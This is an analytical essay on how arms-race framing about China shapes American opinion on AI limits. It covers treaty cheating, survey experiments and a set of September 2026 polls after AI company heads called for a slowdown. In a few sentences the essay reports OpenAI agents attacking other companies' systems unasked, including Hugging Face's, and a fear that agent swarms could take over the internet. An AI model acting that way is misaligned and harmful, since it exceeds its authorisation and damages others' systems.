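**Secret training runs.** Developers create an advanced AI model in a training run, in which many chips process data for weeks or months. An outsider may be able to see the data centre but not what its chips are computing, so a government could break a limit without any visible event like the movement of an army. Secrecy also delays the reward, because voters can't approve of a system until they hear about it. If the president puts the system to public use, he gains more but makes detection more likely.

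Repeated cheating is harder to hide. If each secret run independently has a 20% chance of discovery, the chance that at least one of five is discovered is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. This is just above the threshold in the example, while the chance for a single run is well below it. The president may also care only about what comes out while he is in office, because a breach discovered twenty years later won't lose him votes.

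It also matters who discovers a breach, because an American promise can reassure China through audience costs only if American voters would learn of the breach and believe it happened. Chinese intelligence might discover one and say nothing, to protect its sources. The president would then face no backlash from voters, even if Chinese officials were quite sure of the breach. If Beijing did make an accusation, many Americans would dismiss it. They would be more likely to believe an engineer who came forward from an American laboratory, or an inspector whom both governments had accepted in advance.

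Vague treaty terms make it easier for leaders to deny that they broke a promise. If a treaty banned "dangerous" AI systems, a president could build almost anything and say it was safe. Even an exact limit on the computing power used in a training run would leave room to argue about whether improving an existing model counts as a new run. Snyder and Borghard note that leaders have escaped blame for empty threats by saying that the rival's action was not the kind they had threatened to punish, and the same excuse works for broken promises. Negotiators often need vague wording to reach agreement, but that wording may also let leaders break the treaty with less blame.

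The claim that the rival cheated first is probably the best excuse for a president who has broken a limit. It gives voters new information and a national-interest reason for the decision. In Levy's experiment, those two things together were enough to remove the penalty for a broken promise. Many Americans would also find the claim easy to believe, since most already doubted that China would keep such an agreement.

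In the example, a 25% chance that voters accept the excuse and impose no penalty lowers the expected penalty for detection from 8 points to 6. The chance of detection then has to be above 83% for the promise to hold. If the chance that voters accept the excuse reaches 37.5%, the promise does not hold even when detection is certain.

The excuse that the other side cheated is sometimes true, and an agreement that forbade any response to cheating would be hard to defend. Inspectors who could confirm or reject an accusation would help, because a president who made a false one would risk public contradiction. Without inspectors, each government can expect the other to have a convincing excuse ready for its own public, which gives both a reason to prepare for the agreement to fail.

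## How far the argument about China moves Americans' views on AI

A person who fears AI may still oppose slowing it down if she thinks China will keep developing it. Officials who favour a race rely on this argument, and the four positions lead to different predictions about how well it persuades Americans.

If people mostly follow their leaders, the argument should persuade them when a leader they support makes it. If people judge for themselves, they should respond to what the argument tells them about China rather than to who makes it, and those who have heard it before should hardly change their minds. If elite disagreement matters most, the argument should work well when nobody disputes it and badly when a respected general or a senator from the speaker's own party does. If voters mainly punish leaders for backing down, they should oppose a limit when it looks like giving in to China,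 and hawks should react more strongly than doves.

### Nationalism and the risk of war

Zhang and Dafoe (2019) ran an early experiment on the question as part of a survey of 2,000 Americans. Everyone read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning, with the United States and China spending billions of dollars on AI for purposes such as surveillance, autonomous weapons and cyber operations. About a quarter, chosen at random, read nothing more, while the rest also read one of three short texts, which Appendix B of the report reproduces.

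In the nationalist text, military and industry leaders called for much more government investment to keep America ahead, and a National Security Council official warned in a leaked memo that China had assembled what it needed to win. The war-risk text described how a race could lead both countries to deploy military systems they did not understand or could not control, and quoted Elon Musk calling competition for AI superiority the most likely cause of a third world war. The common-humanity text described the same danger but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking, who said AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation but that researchers could also use it for the good of the world.

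Participants then gave their views on two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, "even if doing so may exacerbate the arms race". The other was that the country should make a serious effort to cooperate with China against the dangers of an arms race, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. The table shows the share who agreed with each.

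| Text | Participants | Invest more in military AI | Cooperate with China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms-race introduction only | 510 | 49% | 49% |
| Nationalism | 505 | 48% | 46% |
| War risk | 493 | 46% | 50% |
| Common humanity | 492 | 50% | 51% |

The nationalist text had no clear effect on either answer. With about 500 people in each group, the margin of error when comparing two groups is around six percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect of three or four points. But a very large effect is unlikely, at least from one short text by an official whom participants could not identify.

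Only the war-risk text changed opinion clearly enough for Zhang and Dafoe to count it as an effect. In their chapter on the experiment, *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, they report that it reduced agreement with military investment by 27%. The share who agreed fell only from 49% to 46%, so the 27% is not a drop in percentage points. People also agreed less strongly and disagreed more often. On a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement), the average among people who gave an opinion fell from about 0.62 to 0.43, with a margin of error of roughly 0.16.

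Even that result is somewhat uncertain. Testing three texts on two statements makes six comparisons. If no text had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one would look significant at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. The common-humanity text described the danger in the same words and had no such effect. Musk's mention of a world war may have made the difference, or the result may have been partly luck.

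The experiment is also a weak test of race framing, because the comparison group read about an arms race too. It measures the effect of a further argument on people who have just read that a race is under way. A stronger test would need a comparison group that read about AI without any mention of China.

The most useful finding may be that people did not treat the two policies as alternatives. The correlation between their answers was −0.05 (*Appendix C*), so a person's view on one policy barely predicted their view on the other. It would have been close to −1 if supporters of each policy had opposed the other. Among people who had read the war-risk text, the correlation was somewhat stronger, at −0.12. Zhang and Dafoe concluded that anyone warning the public about an arms race has to explain that military investment may make cooperation less likely.

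Agreeing with the cooperation statement did not necessarily mean supporting mutual restraint either. The statement's examples of cooperation included common safety standards and joint research by American and Chinese laboratories, and joint research could speed up AI development.

### The same warning from Biden and from Trump

The nationalist text came from an unnamed official, so it could not show whether people listen more to leaders of their own party. The political scientist Rachel Myrick tested this in 2019 by attributing a general warning about foreign threats to either the Trump administration or nonpartisan experts. Her results suggested that attributing it to the Trump administration pushed Democrats and Republicans further apart on policy towards China.

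Other researchers repeated the experiment in September 2023 with 3,335 Democrats and Republicans, and added a version in which the warning came from the Biden administration. The warning, which drew on real intelligence assessments, described a growing risk of conflict, a Chinese military able to project power globally, and Chinese spying that threatened America's technological competitiveness. A comparison group read no warning.

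This time the warning increased support for tougher policies among both Democrats and Republicans, whether it came from Trump or Biden. The policies were higher military spending, less trade and scientific exchange with China, and financial support for American companies in strategic industries. The warning did not significantly increase the belief that China was a threat, perhaps because most people already held it. It may have increased support for the policies simply by reminding people of China just before they answered questions about them.

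The researchers think party labels had little effect because the parties had largely come to agree about China by 2023. That explanation fits the view that people follow their leaders, since Zaller's model predicts that people in both parties will accept a message that leaders on both sides share. It also fits the view that people judge a message more by its content than by its speaker. The experiment cannot separate these two views because it did not vary how far the parties agreed.

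This suggests that Trump's argument about China and AI could reach Democrats who reject most of what he says. But none of the four policies involved slowing down American technology, and a person could support all of them and still want strict rules for AI companies. The participants also wrote down their thoughts about the warning before answering, which probably made it more memorable than a remark on the news.

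Biden's warning increased support for restricting scientific exchange more among Democrats than among Republicans, which narrowed the gap between the parties. Democratic politicians who try to look tough on China while campaigning for AI safety could therefore make their own voters less willing to accept the contact between scientists that a joint limit on AI would probably require.

People may also judge a technology partly by who owns it. *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, by Zhang and Zu, reports a pilot in which 199 Americans considered whether the government should encourage or restrict a technology such as AI or electric vehicles. Average support for encouraging an advanced technology was 3.5 if it was domestic and 2.6 if it belonged to a competing country. The exact gap is uncertain because the sample was small, and people who want to keep out Chinese AI don't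 necessarily want to build American AI faster.

### Messages about AI without China

Most experiments on AI messages leave China out, but they show how much a message can change opinion about AI. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) gave some people a single sentence about how AI could improve lives and others one about how it could end humanity. Support for developing AI was 59% after the hopeful sentence, 55% after the frightening one, and 58% among people who read neither.

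Longer texts can shift opinion more. In a May 2024 experiment with about 3,000 Americans, some participants read a mock news article of roughly 400 words on either the benefits or the risks of AI. The article on risks lowered support for developing AI by 0.67 points on a seven-point scale, while the article on benefits raised it by 0.24. Reading about risks also increased support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, but reading about benefits did not reduce it.

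If bad news about AI persuades people more than good news does, promises of growth and better medicine may be a poor answer to public worry. The argument about China would then have an advantage, because it responds to people's fear of AI with another fear, of what China might do with it. The 2024 experiment didn't make participants choose between the two fears, so it can't show which is stronger.

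*How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation* (Mitts and Raviv, 2024) bears more directly on the dispute over elite cues. Its experiment varied both the content of a message and its source, which makes it possible to separate the effect of an argument from the effect of the person making it. The messages were about racial bias, automation at work and the social effects of language models. People may have some experience of these domestic subjects, so a president's word might count for more on China's progress.

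Campaigners have tested many messages too, but often on subjects other than China. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) covers experiments with 7,867 American adults, and all the messages concerned AI and the bias in it. So the evidence on how to talk to Americans about unfair algorithms is far more extensive than the evidence on how they react when a president tells them that slowing down means losing to China.

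An opponent of restraint could also attack the person making the argument instead of the argument itself. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic policy misconception they held, which ChatGPT tried to correct over three rounds. Some first read a short message that the chatbot was biased against their party, which made the conversation 28% less persuasive. If people react to human experts the same way, a president could weaken a scientist's warning about AI by calling the scientist a partisan, though the warning might keep most of its effect.

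### Why voters can want both leadership and strict rules

Polls have found support both for American leadership in AI and for rules that could end it. In April 2026, Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter rules and keeping the lead. In June, Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults how important it was for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. The table compares these questions with one that mentions neither China nor leadership.

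| Survey | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | How important it is for America to lead in AI | 43% extremely or very important, 34% somewhat, 22% not too or not at all |
| Change Research, April 2026 | Stricter rules, "even if it means potentially ceding the lead in AI to China" | Majority for stricter rules |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026 | Whether the government has done too much or too little to regulate AI | 65% too little, 8% too much |

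Pew's top two groups add up to 77% who thought leadership at least somewhat important. If more than 50% would accept stricter rules at the risk of losing the lead, at least 27% of the public must hold both views. This figure is approximate because the surveys covered slightly different populations. The two views are compatible, since these people value leadership but value safety more.

A little arithmetic shows how one person can give both answers. Let *S* be the value she places on the safety that strict rules would bring, *L* the value she places on American leadership, and *p* the chance that the rules would cost America its lead. She should choose strict rules if:

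S > p × L

If *S* is 4 and *L* is 6, leadership matters more to her than the extra safety. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that the rules would cost America its lead, her expected loss is 3, which is less than *S*, so she prefers the rules. At 90%, the expected loss is 5.4 and she prefers to race. Pew's question is only about *L*, while Change Research's is about the whole comparison, and its word "potentially" lets voters assume that *p* is small.

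The argument about China could therefore work without changing anyone's values, if a president convinced people that the loss was nearly certain. Similarly, support for autonomous weapons rose when Gallup asked people to suppose that other nations already had them. In the Change Research poll, the loss was only a possibility.

Some voters may also have rejected the idea that America had a lead to lose. Few people in Pew's survey thought it was ahead. People who think China already leads might worry little about giving up an American lead, or they might be even more alarmed by the prospect of slower progress. They might answer differently if asked about falling *further* behind.

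Change Research had found much the same pattern in March 2025, when it asked 2,299 voters about rules that could make American companies less competitive globally. A majority preferred stricter rules, and a majority also supported keeping America's lead and slowing China's AI development. The preference for rules therefore did not depend on one wording, since the 2025 question mentioned a general loss of competitiveness and the 2026 question mentioned losing the lead to China. In April 2026, Republicans were more opposed to regulation than other voters, but more of them wanted it than opposed it, even when the question mentioned China.

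Other polls ask people about American leadership without asking them to give anything up for it. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) is one example. It is fair evidence that Americans want to win, but not that they would accept more danger to do so. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reported a poll in which safeguards were more popular than the belief that America should lead China in technology. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations that wants protection from AI companies, paid for the poll. Even if the pollsters were scrupulous, people rated the two things separately and were not asked to choose between them.

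Voters can want AI developed safely and still want to keep it from China. In an earlier poll of 1,040 Americans that TIME reported, 63% of voters thought it should be illegal to export powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China, and 14% disagreed. Support for a ban was 73% among Republicans and 59% among Democrats. Some of these voters presumably also wanted careful development at home, and they might support slowing American companies while denying technology to China. That policy would be a form of restraint, but it would give Beijing little reason to join in.

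Young Americans also cared less about leadership, with only 26% of those under 30 telling Pew it was extremely or very important, compared with 56% of those aged 65 and over. This may be because younger people have other worries about AI, such as jobs, or because they don't remember the Cold War. If they keep this view as they age, framing AI as a race could gradually lose some of its appeal, but they may come to think more like their parents.

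### A treaty after hearing the case against it

If a survey question proposes a joint limit, China would have to slow down too. America would then lose its lead mainly if China cheated, so *p* becomes roughly the chance of cheating that goes undetected. Some people who would reject a unilateral slowdown should therefore support American restraint if the question makes it conditional on proof of China's compliance. Respondents to Zhang and Dafoe's survey gave, on average, a 48% chance that the two countries could cooperate to make AI safe and aligned with human values, and a 40% chance that they could cooperate to prevent AI surveillance that violates civil liberties.

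The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) comes closest to testing the argument about cheating. Its 1,202 participants considered the proposed treaty banning autonomous weapons, which United Nations inspectors would enforce. They read an argument for the treaty, that a swarm of such weapons could kill thousands of civilians, and 81% found it convincing. They also read an argument against it, that AI weapons could be more accurate than people and keep soldiers safe, and that countries that refused to sign, or signed and cheated, would gain an advantage. This argument was convincing to 60%, including 65% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats.

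At least 41% must have found both arguments convincing. Most participants in this survey supported the treaty in the end, so many evidently accepted that cheating was a real problem and still wanted the ban. But the opposing argument did not name China, and it combined the danger of cheating with the benefits of the weapons. Everyone saw both sides, so the survey had no comparison group for measuring how much the opposing argument reduced support.

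A deliberative survey like this gives each side equal space and attention, which rarely happens in politics. A president can repeat his argument every day, while a supporter of the treaty struggles to get on television. The results are therefore a better guide to what Americans might support after a fair debate than to what they would support after an ordinary campaign.

### From one message to months of argument

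Experiments with a single message may underestimate repetition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hearing the argument about China raises support for a race by 2 points and that 80% of the increase survives from one week to the next. If everyone heard it once a week, the increase would build up to:

2 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 10 points

If only half the increase survived each week, the total would be 4 points. How long effects last therefore matters as much as their initial size. In two experiments on breaking up large technology companies, researchers exposed people to partisan media once, measured their opinions again later, and found that the persuasive effect could persist. It would be risky to assume the same for AI and China, but not every experimental effect disappears within days.

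An experiment can also exaggerate the effect of a message, because participants have to read it. If only a quarter of the public heard the argument in a given week, the 10 points would fall to 2.5. Opposing messages would also reduce the effect. If everyone heard the argument but also heard a warning about AI that lowered support for the race by 1 point a week, and the warning's effect faded at the same rate, the total would be 5 points. People also get bored, so the tenth repetition of a slogan probably changes fewer minds than the first.

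Americans had also heard about the race long before the polls of 2026, which makes the argument's effect harder to measure. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies promoted the idea while winning defence contracts, and how Biden's administration later restricted China's access to advanced chips. An experiment in 2026 would therefore compare people who had just heard the argument again with people who had last heard it a week or a month before. If the experiment found no effect, the argument might be weak, or it might already have persuaded everyone it could.

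Americans seem to have absorbed at least the idea of rivalry. In a 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, only 5% expected AI to have a positive impact on US–China relations, the lowest share among seven subjects. Yet worry about AI had grown while the administration was describing AI as a race. If the argument had already persuaded most of the people it could, it had made them see China as a competitor without making them much less afraid of AI.

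Party cues may also work slowly. According to The Washington Times (2026), Republicans and Democrats had roughly the same view of AI companies in 2024, but by 2026 Republicans viewed them more favourably and Democrats much less favourably. A Republican president's embrace of the industry could have gradually caused this split, though Democrats might also have been reacting directly to what the companies did. Either way, a single experiment in 2024 would not have detected a change that took two years.

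Opinion on regulation had divided far less sharply. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to explain why AI had not become a strongly polarising issue. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pooled answers from seven countries, including the United States, and found that support for regulation did not depend on political ideology but was higher among people who knew more about AI. The finding about knowledge is some evidence against the idea that attentive people will be the first to adopt their leaders' enthusiasm for a race, though a pattern across seven countries may not hold in the United States alone.

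A better experiment would follow the same Americans for several months. Some would regularly receive the argument about China from a leader they trust, others would also receive replies from generals or AI company heads, and a comparison group would receive neither. Researchers would ask all three groups separate questions about domestic rules and a joint limit. They still couldn't keep the comparison group away from the news. The September 2026 quarrel between AI company heads and Trump over a slowdown exposed the whole country to both messages. It is therefore more realistic than any experiment, but it leaves no group of Americans who heard only one side.

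## The test of September 2026, when AI company heads asked for a slowdown and Trump refused

In September 2026 Americans heard the heads of the leading AI companies ask for a slowdown and President Trump refuse. This was an unplanned, rough test of whether people take their views from leaders. Republicans who follow Trump should have become less worried about the pace of AI, while those who judge for themselves should have stayed worried.

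### Who said what

On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay arguing that companies must improve their AI models more slowly. He gave two reasons. First, AI had advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

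Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each leading company with the same kind of access as employees, and he committed Anthropic to this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify compliance, and this is the only step that would be mutual restraint. Amodei also wrote that the United States could keep its lead in AI under a coordinated slowdown, so he was not asking Americans to give it up.

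By that night Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with him, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026). Musk posted "Dario is right", and Altman told OpenAI's employees that the company was considering slowing down, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, had dissented two days earlier.

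Trump replied on Sunday from his golf resort in Ireland. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reported that he wanted to keep America ahead of China "because whoever wins AI wins". He attributed the warnings to unnamed "negative forces" and said the things they raised would not happen. But he also said "we can put guardrails", so his first reply did not reject safety rules outright.

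His language soon became harsher. ABC News' *Trump breaks with many Republican midterm candidates, voters on key tech issues* (2026) reports that he called the concerns a "hoax" and argued that regulation would put American companies at a disadvantage to China. He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart" president, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

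Other Republicans' responses differed from Trump's. House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted "some guardrails" and a meeting with industry leaders, though he called losing the lead to China a national security threat and told people not to panic. Mike Rogers, the party's Senate candidate in Michigan, went further and called for slowing AI development so that the government could catch up. He presented the slowdown as part of a national security framework, which may have made it easier for hawkish voters to accept. His Democratic opponent, Abdul El-Sayed, said Rogers would do whatever Trump wanted anyway. In Texas, the Republican candidate Ken Paxton campaigned as a critic of big technology companies but took no position on the safety warnings.

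Conservative readers also saw attacks on Amodei himself. An editorial in the Washington Free Beacon, *Hey Dario* (2026), said he "must be the most annoying CEO in the country". Democrats, by contrast, heard their House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, call for action to slow AI development and cite the company heads in support.

### The polls and their timing

Six polls came out in the second half of September or early October, but not all measured opinion after Trump's reply. The New York Times/Siena poll, reported in Rothschild's *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (2026), appeared on the morning of 15 September, so most of its interviews probably took place before he spoke. Politico's poll, summarised in Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026), came out the next day, so it is unclear whether its interviews took place before or after his reply. CBS News' *Will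 AI harm humans?* (2026) followed on 18 September.

A survey of likely voters on 15 and 16 September is the most useful for timing, because all its interviews took place within three days of the reply. Its one-page summary, *Trump and AI* (2026), names no pollster. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which wants stronger AI safety rules, probably ran the survey, because AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), from June, has the same layout, the same sample size of 1,007 and nearly the same weighting. If AIPI ran it, the pollster had an interest in finding support for safety, though the questions were short and fairly neutral.

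AP-NORC (2026) interviewed the largest sample, about two weeks after the quarrel began. Quinnipiac University released its AI poll on 30 September.

| Poll | Interviews | Before 13 September? | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYT/Siena | Published 15 September | Probably mostly | Voters | Party trusted more on AI | Republicans 42%, Democrats 40% |
| Politico | Published 16 September | Unclear | Americans | Whether AI could destroy humanity, and whether slowing down is acceptable if America might fall behind | 63% saw a real possibility, opinion split on slowing down |
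| *Trump and AI* | 15–16 September | No | 1,007 likely voters | "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?" | Safety 76%, innovation 12% |
| CBS News | Published 18 September | Unclear | Americans | Pace of AI development | Most would slow it but not stop it |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | No | 2,140 adults | Pace of AI development in the United States | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |
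| Quinnipiac University | Published 30 September | Almost certainly not | Adults | What American AI companies should do about pace | Stop until safety can be evaluated 30%, slow down 47% |

The three questions about pace were worded differently but gave fairly similar results, so one pollster's phrasing is unlikely to have created the majority for slower development. But none of the questions in the table was about a slowdown that China would share, although Amodei's plan included coordination with authoritarian governments.

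### Where the parties divided

The gap between Democrats and Republicans was small on safety, moderate on the pace of AI development, and large on Trump. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) gives the party figures on pace as approximate fractions, while the survey of likely voters gives exact percentages.

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
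|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | About 75% | About 50% | not reported |
| Prioritise safety | 80% | 73% | 77% |
| Prioritise innovation | 10% | 18% | 10% |
| Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy | 4% | 40% | 15% |
| Disapprove of it | 86% | 18% | 50% |
| Not sure about it | 10% | 42% | 36% |
| Think Trump puts innovation first | 63% | 42% | 60% |
| Think Trump puts safety first | 3% | 28% | 9% |

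The seven-point difference on safety could easily be chance. If about 400 respondents belonged to each party, the margin of error for the difference would be roughly eight points. The gap of around 25 points on pace is much more reliable. AP-NORC interviewed 1,066 Democrats and 669 Republicans, counting people who lean towards a party, with margins of 4.3 and 4.7 points, so the margin for the difference is √(4.3² + 4.7²), or about 6.4 points.

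The available results on China are less exact but point in the same direction. AP-NORC found that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call competing with countries like China highly important. In the Politico poll, people who prioritized staying ahead of other countries were particularly likely to be Trump voters.

Only 40% of Republicans approved of Trump's AI policy, while 77% approved of his performance as president, mostly because many were unsure about the policy rather than opposed to it. Only 18% disapproved of his AI policy, fewer than the 23% who disapproved of his performance overall.

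Voters who disliked Trump's policy also had no obvious party to turn to. About four in ten Americans told AP-NORC that they trusted neither party on AI, and only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better at handling it. A poll question that offers "neither" as an answer will therefore produce different results from one that requires people to choose a party.

### What moved

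Few pollsters asked the same question before and after the September messages, so most polls can't show whether the messages changed opinion. Quinnipiac University asked in both March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September, 53% expected more harm and 34% more good, little changed from March. This is surprising, because the Hugging Face attack, the resignation of a worried Anthropic employee and the quarrel between Trump and the company heads all came between the two polls.

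Quinnipiac's results on regulation are harder to compare because the questions differed. In March, 74% said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, according to ABC News. In September, 91% called guardrails important, but a person could think that and still be satisfied with the existing ones.

General views of AI may have improved slightly. In Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), 46% viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably in a survey on 1–5 October, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. If each poll had about 1,000 respondents, a change of less than about four points could be chance, so the fall in unfavourable views is slightly more convincing than the rise in favourable ones. People had heard both good and bad news about AI, and some of the good news may have mattered more than anything Trump said. People can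 also like AI more because they use it more, and still want companies to slow down.

Trump's rating on AI had worsened before he answered Amodei. UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026), published on 14 September, found that 57% thought he had handled AI poorly, seven points more than in March. The poll's interviews almost certainly finished before his remarks in Ireland. Since March, Americans had either seen more of his AI policy and liked it less, or become angrier about related matters such as data centres.

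Other pollsters also asked about his handling of AI, but their results do not form a proper series. Puck (2026), a news outlet, asked voters in July, and Reuters/Ipsos asked registered voters in November. Surveys also differ in how many people end up unsure, which can make disapproval look higher or lower. Leaving out everyone without a view gives a slightly fairer comparison:

disapproval among people with a view = disapprove ÷ (approve + disapprove)

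| Poll | When | Approve | Disapprove | Disapprove, among people with a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puck | July | 30% | 47% | 61% |
| UMass Poll | Published 14 September | 23% ("well") | 57% ("poorly") | 71% |
| *Trump and AI* | 15–16 September | 19% | 52% | 73% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | November | 26% | 56% | 68% |

The three later figures are close together, given how much the samples and questions differed. They are no evidence that Trump's reply either persuaded the country or provoked a large new backlash. Before adjustment, AP-NORC's late-September figure of 67% disapproval among all adults is higher than the others, but that may only be because fewer people gave no answer. In October, most voters told Reuters/Ipsos that neither the Trump administration nor Congress took the risks of AI seriously enough, as Political Wire reported in *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously*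 (2026).

Polls on which party handles AI better could suggest a shift towards Democrats. Republicans had a two-point edge in the NYT/Siena poll, well within its margin of error. A week later Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave Democrats a significant advantage, and in October Navigator Research gave them a small one. Perhaps Trump's reply reduced trust in his party somewhat. But the three pollsters used different methods, and Democrats already led on every other issue in the NYT/Siena poll, so their later lead on AI may have been part of a more general advantage.

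### Did Republicans resist Trump or follow him on China?

One reading of these results is that Republicans still wanted safety despite Trump's position. Two or three days after he dismissed the warnings, 73% of them put safety ahead of innovation. After two weeks of harsher language, about half still thought AI was developing too fast. If Republicans had adopted his view, both figures should have been much lower.

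Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) gives some support to this reading. It found that 71% preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails, while 39% planned to vote for a Republican for the House. If both figures cover the same voters, at least 10% of them (71 + 39 − 100), or about a quarter of the Republican vote, preferred such candidates and still planned to vote Republican. These voters had not changed parties over AI, as Lenz would expect.

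But many Republicans may not have known that they disagreed with Trump. Only 42% thought he put innovation first, while 28% thought he put safety first and the rest were unsure. In Zaller's model, people must receive a message before they can accept it. The Republicans who knowingly disagreed with Trump on this question were those who preferred safety and thought he preferred innovation. Since 73% preferred safety, this group could have been as small as 15% of Republicans and no larger than 42%.

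"Safety" is also easy to support when a question mentions no downside. Trump had said that guardrails were possible, and Johnson had asked for some, so a loyal Republican could choose safety without contradicting either. Safety can also mean protection from people who use AI. Quinnipiac University found that 52% of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own. Someone whose main fear is that China will use AI as a weapon might regard an American lead as the safest outcome.

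The other reading is that Republicans split from Democrats specifically over competition with China. This fits AP-NORC's results on national priorities and the Politico poll, where fear of extinction was widespread but people disagreed once slowing down meant possibly falling behind. Trump's voters were more likely to accept the argument that America has to build something because China is building it. Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah, rejected that argument when she spoke to Ortutay and Sanders.

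This explanation has two problems. First, Pew found in June, before any of the September messages, that Republicans were 20 points more likely than Democrats to call American leadership in AI extremely or very important. Trump's reply cannot have caused that gap, though his older speeches about the race might have. Second, apart from views of Trump, the largest reliable gap between the parties in late September was on a question about pace that did not mention China.

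The parties therefore seem to have agreed on safety as a goal but divided over what to give up for it. Republicans were less willing to slow down, whether or not anyone mentioned China. Some may have been following Trump, but Republicans also gave economic growth a higher priority and viewed AI more favourably, which could explain their reluctance. A voter who thinks AI is useful for business might not want it delayed. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in New Mexico, told the Associated Press that people might rely on AI too much but that its speed did not bother her.

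The gap could also have come from Democrats becoming more worried while Republicans stayed the same. Jeffries endorsed a slowdown at the same time as Trump rejected one, so Democrats received a cue from their own side. A poll taken only after the quarrel cannot show which party's views changed.

### How a real effect could stay hidden

Steady poll results do not prove that cues had no effect. In a hypothetical case, Trump's reply might lower worry among Republicans by 8 points while the company heads' warning raised it by 8. Polls would then show no change, even though both messages had changed opinion.

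Neither message was completely new. In July, Altman had said on a podcast that OpenAI might have to pace its development, as quoted in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026). The same month, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed a letter calling on Washington to support an international effort to help the world pace AI, though it did not ask any company to slow down yet (Fortune, 2026). Trump had dismissed fears of extinction on 10 September, two days before Amodei's essay, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). People who followed the subject closely might therefore have made up their minds in August. Pollsters who compared early and late September would then find little change and wrongly conclude that such people ignore cues.

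Events could also have affected opinion directly. OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies' systems, and people could find that frightening whatever Amodei or Trump said about it. But most people learned about it from news reports that quoted experts and company heads, so it is very hard to separate the incident's effect from that of the cues.

The company heads were poor messengers for testing elite cues, because about three-quarters of Americans had little or no trust in them. Amodei's critics gave people further reasons to doubt him. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He agreed that an unrestrained race was dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself. If public opinion moved little after Amodei's essay, that would therefore show little about how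 people would respond to a general or a pastor they trusted.

Finally, each poll interviewed different people. Even if AP-NORC had also asked its question about pace on 10 September, with the same number of Republicans, the margin of error for the change would have been about 6.6 points, so a politically important fall of five points among Republicans would have been easy to miss. Party membership can also change. If 55 of 100 Republicans think AI is moving too fast, and five of those 55 stop calling themselves Republicans, the share falls from 55% to about 53%, although nobody has changed their mind about AI.

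### The panel study that would have settled it

A panel study like those Lenz used would have avoided most of these problems. Researchers could have questioned about 3,000 Americans in August, again in the week after Trump's reply, and a third time in October. They would have needed to ask about pace in the same words each time, and also to ask what people had heard about Amodei's proposal, what they believed Trump's position was, and how they rated his handling of AI.

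Interviewing the same people also makes small changes easier to detect. Let *u* be the share of a group that becomes worried about pace, *d* the share that stops worrying, and *N* the number of people in the group. The margin of error for the net change is then approximately:

1.96 × √((u + d − (u − d)²) ÷ N)

If a poll interviewed the same 1,000 Republicans twice, and 6% became worried while 10% stopped worrying, the share who were worried would fall by 4 points, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points. With two separate samples of 1,000 Republicans, the margin would be about 4.4 points, so the same fall could be due to chance.

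The most informative people would be Republicans who thought in August that AI was moving too fast and then learned that Trump disagreed. They could drop their worry, or keep it and think less of his AI policy. If many dropped it while similar Republicans who missed his reply did not, that would be good evidence that they took his cue. The comparison would be imperfect because people who hear the news differ from people who don't, but researchers could use the August answers to compare Republicans who started with similar views and paid similar attention to politics.

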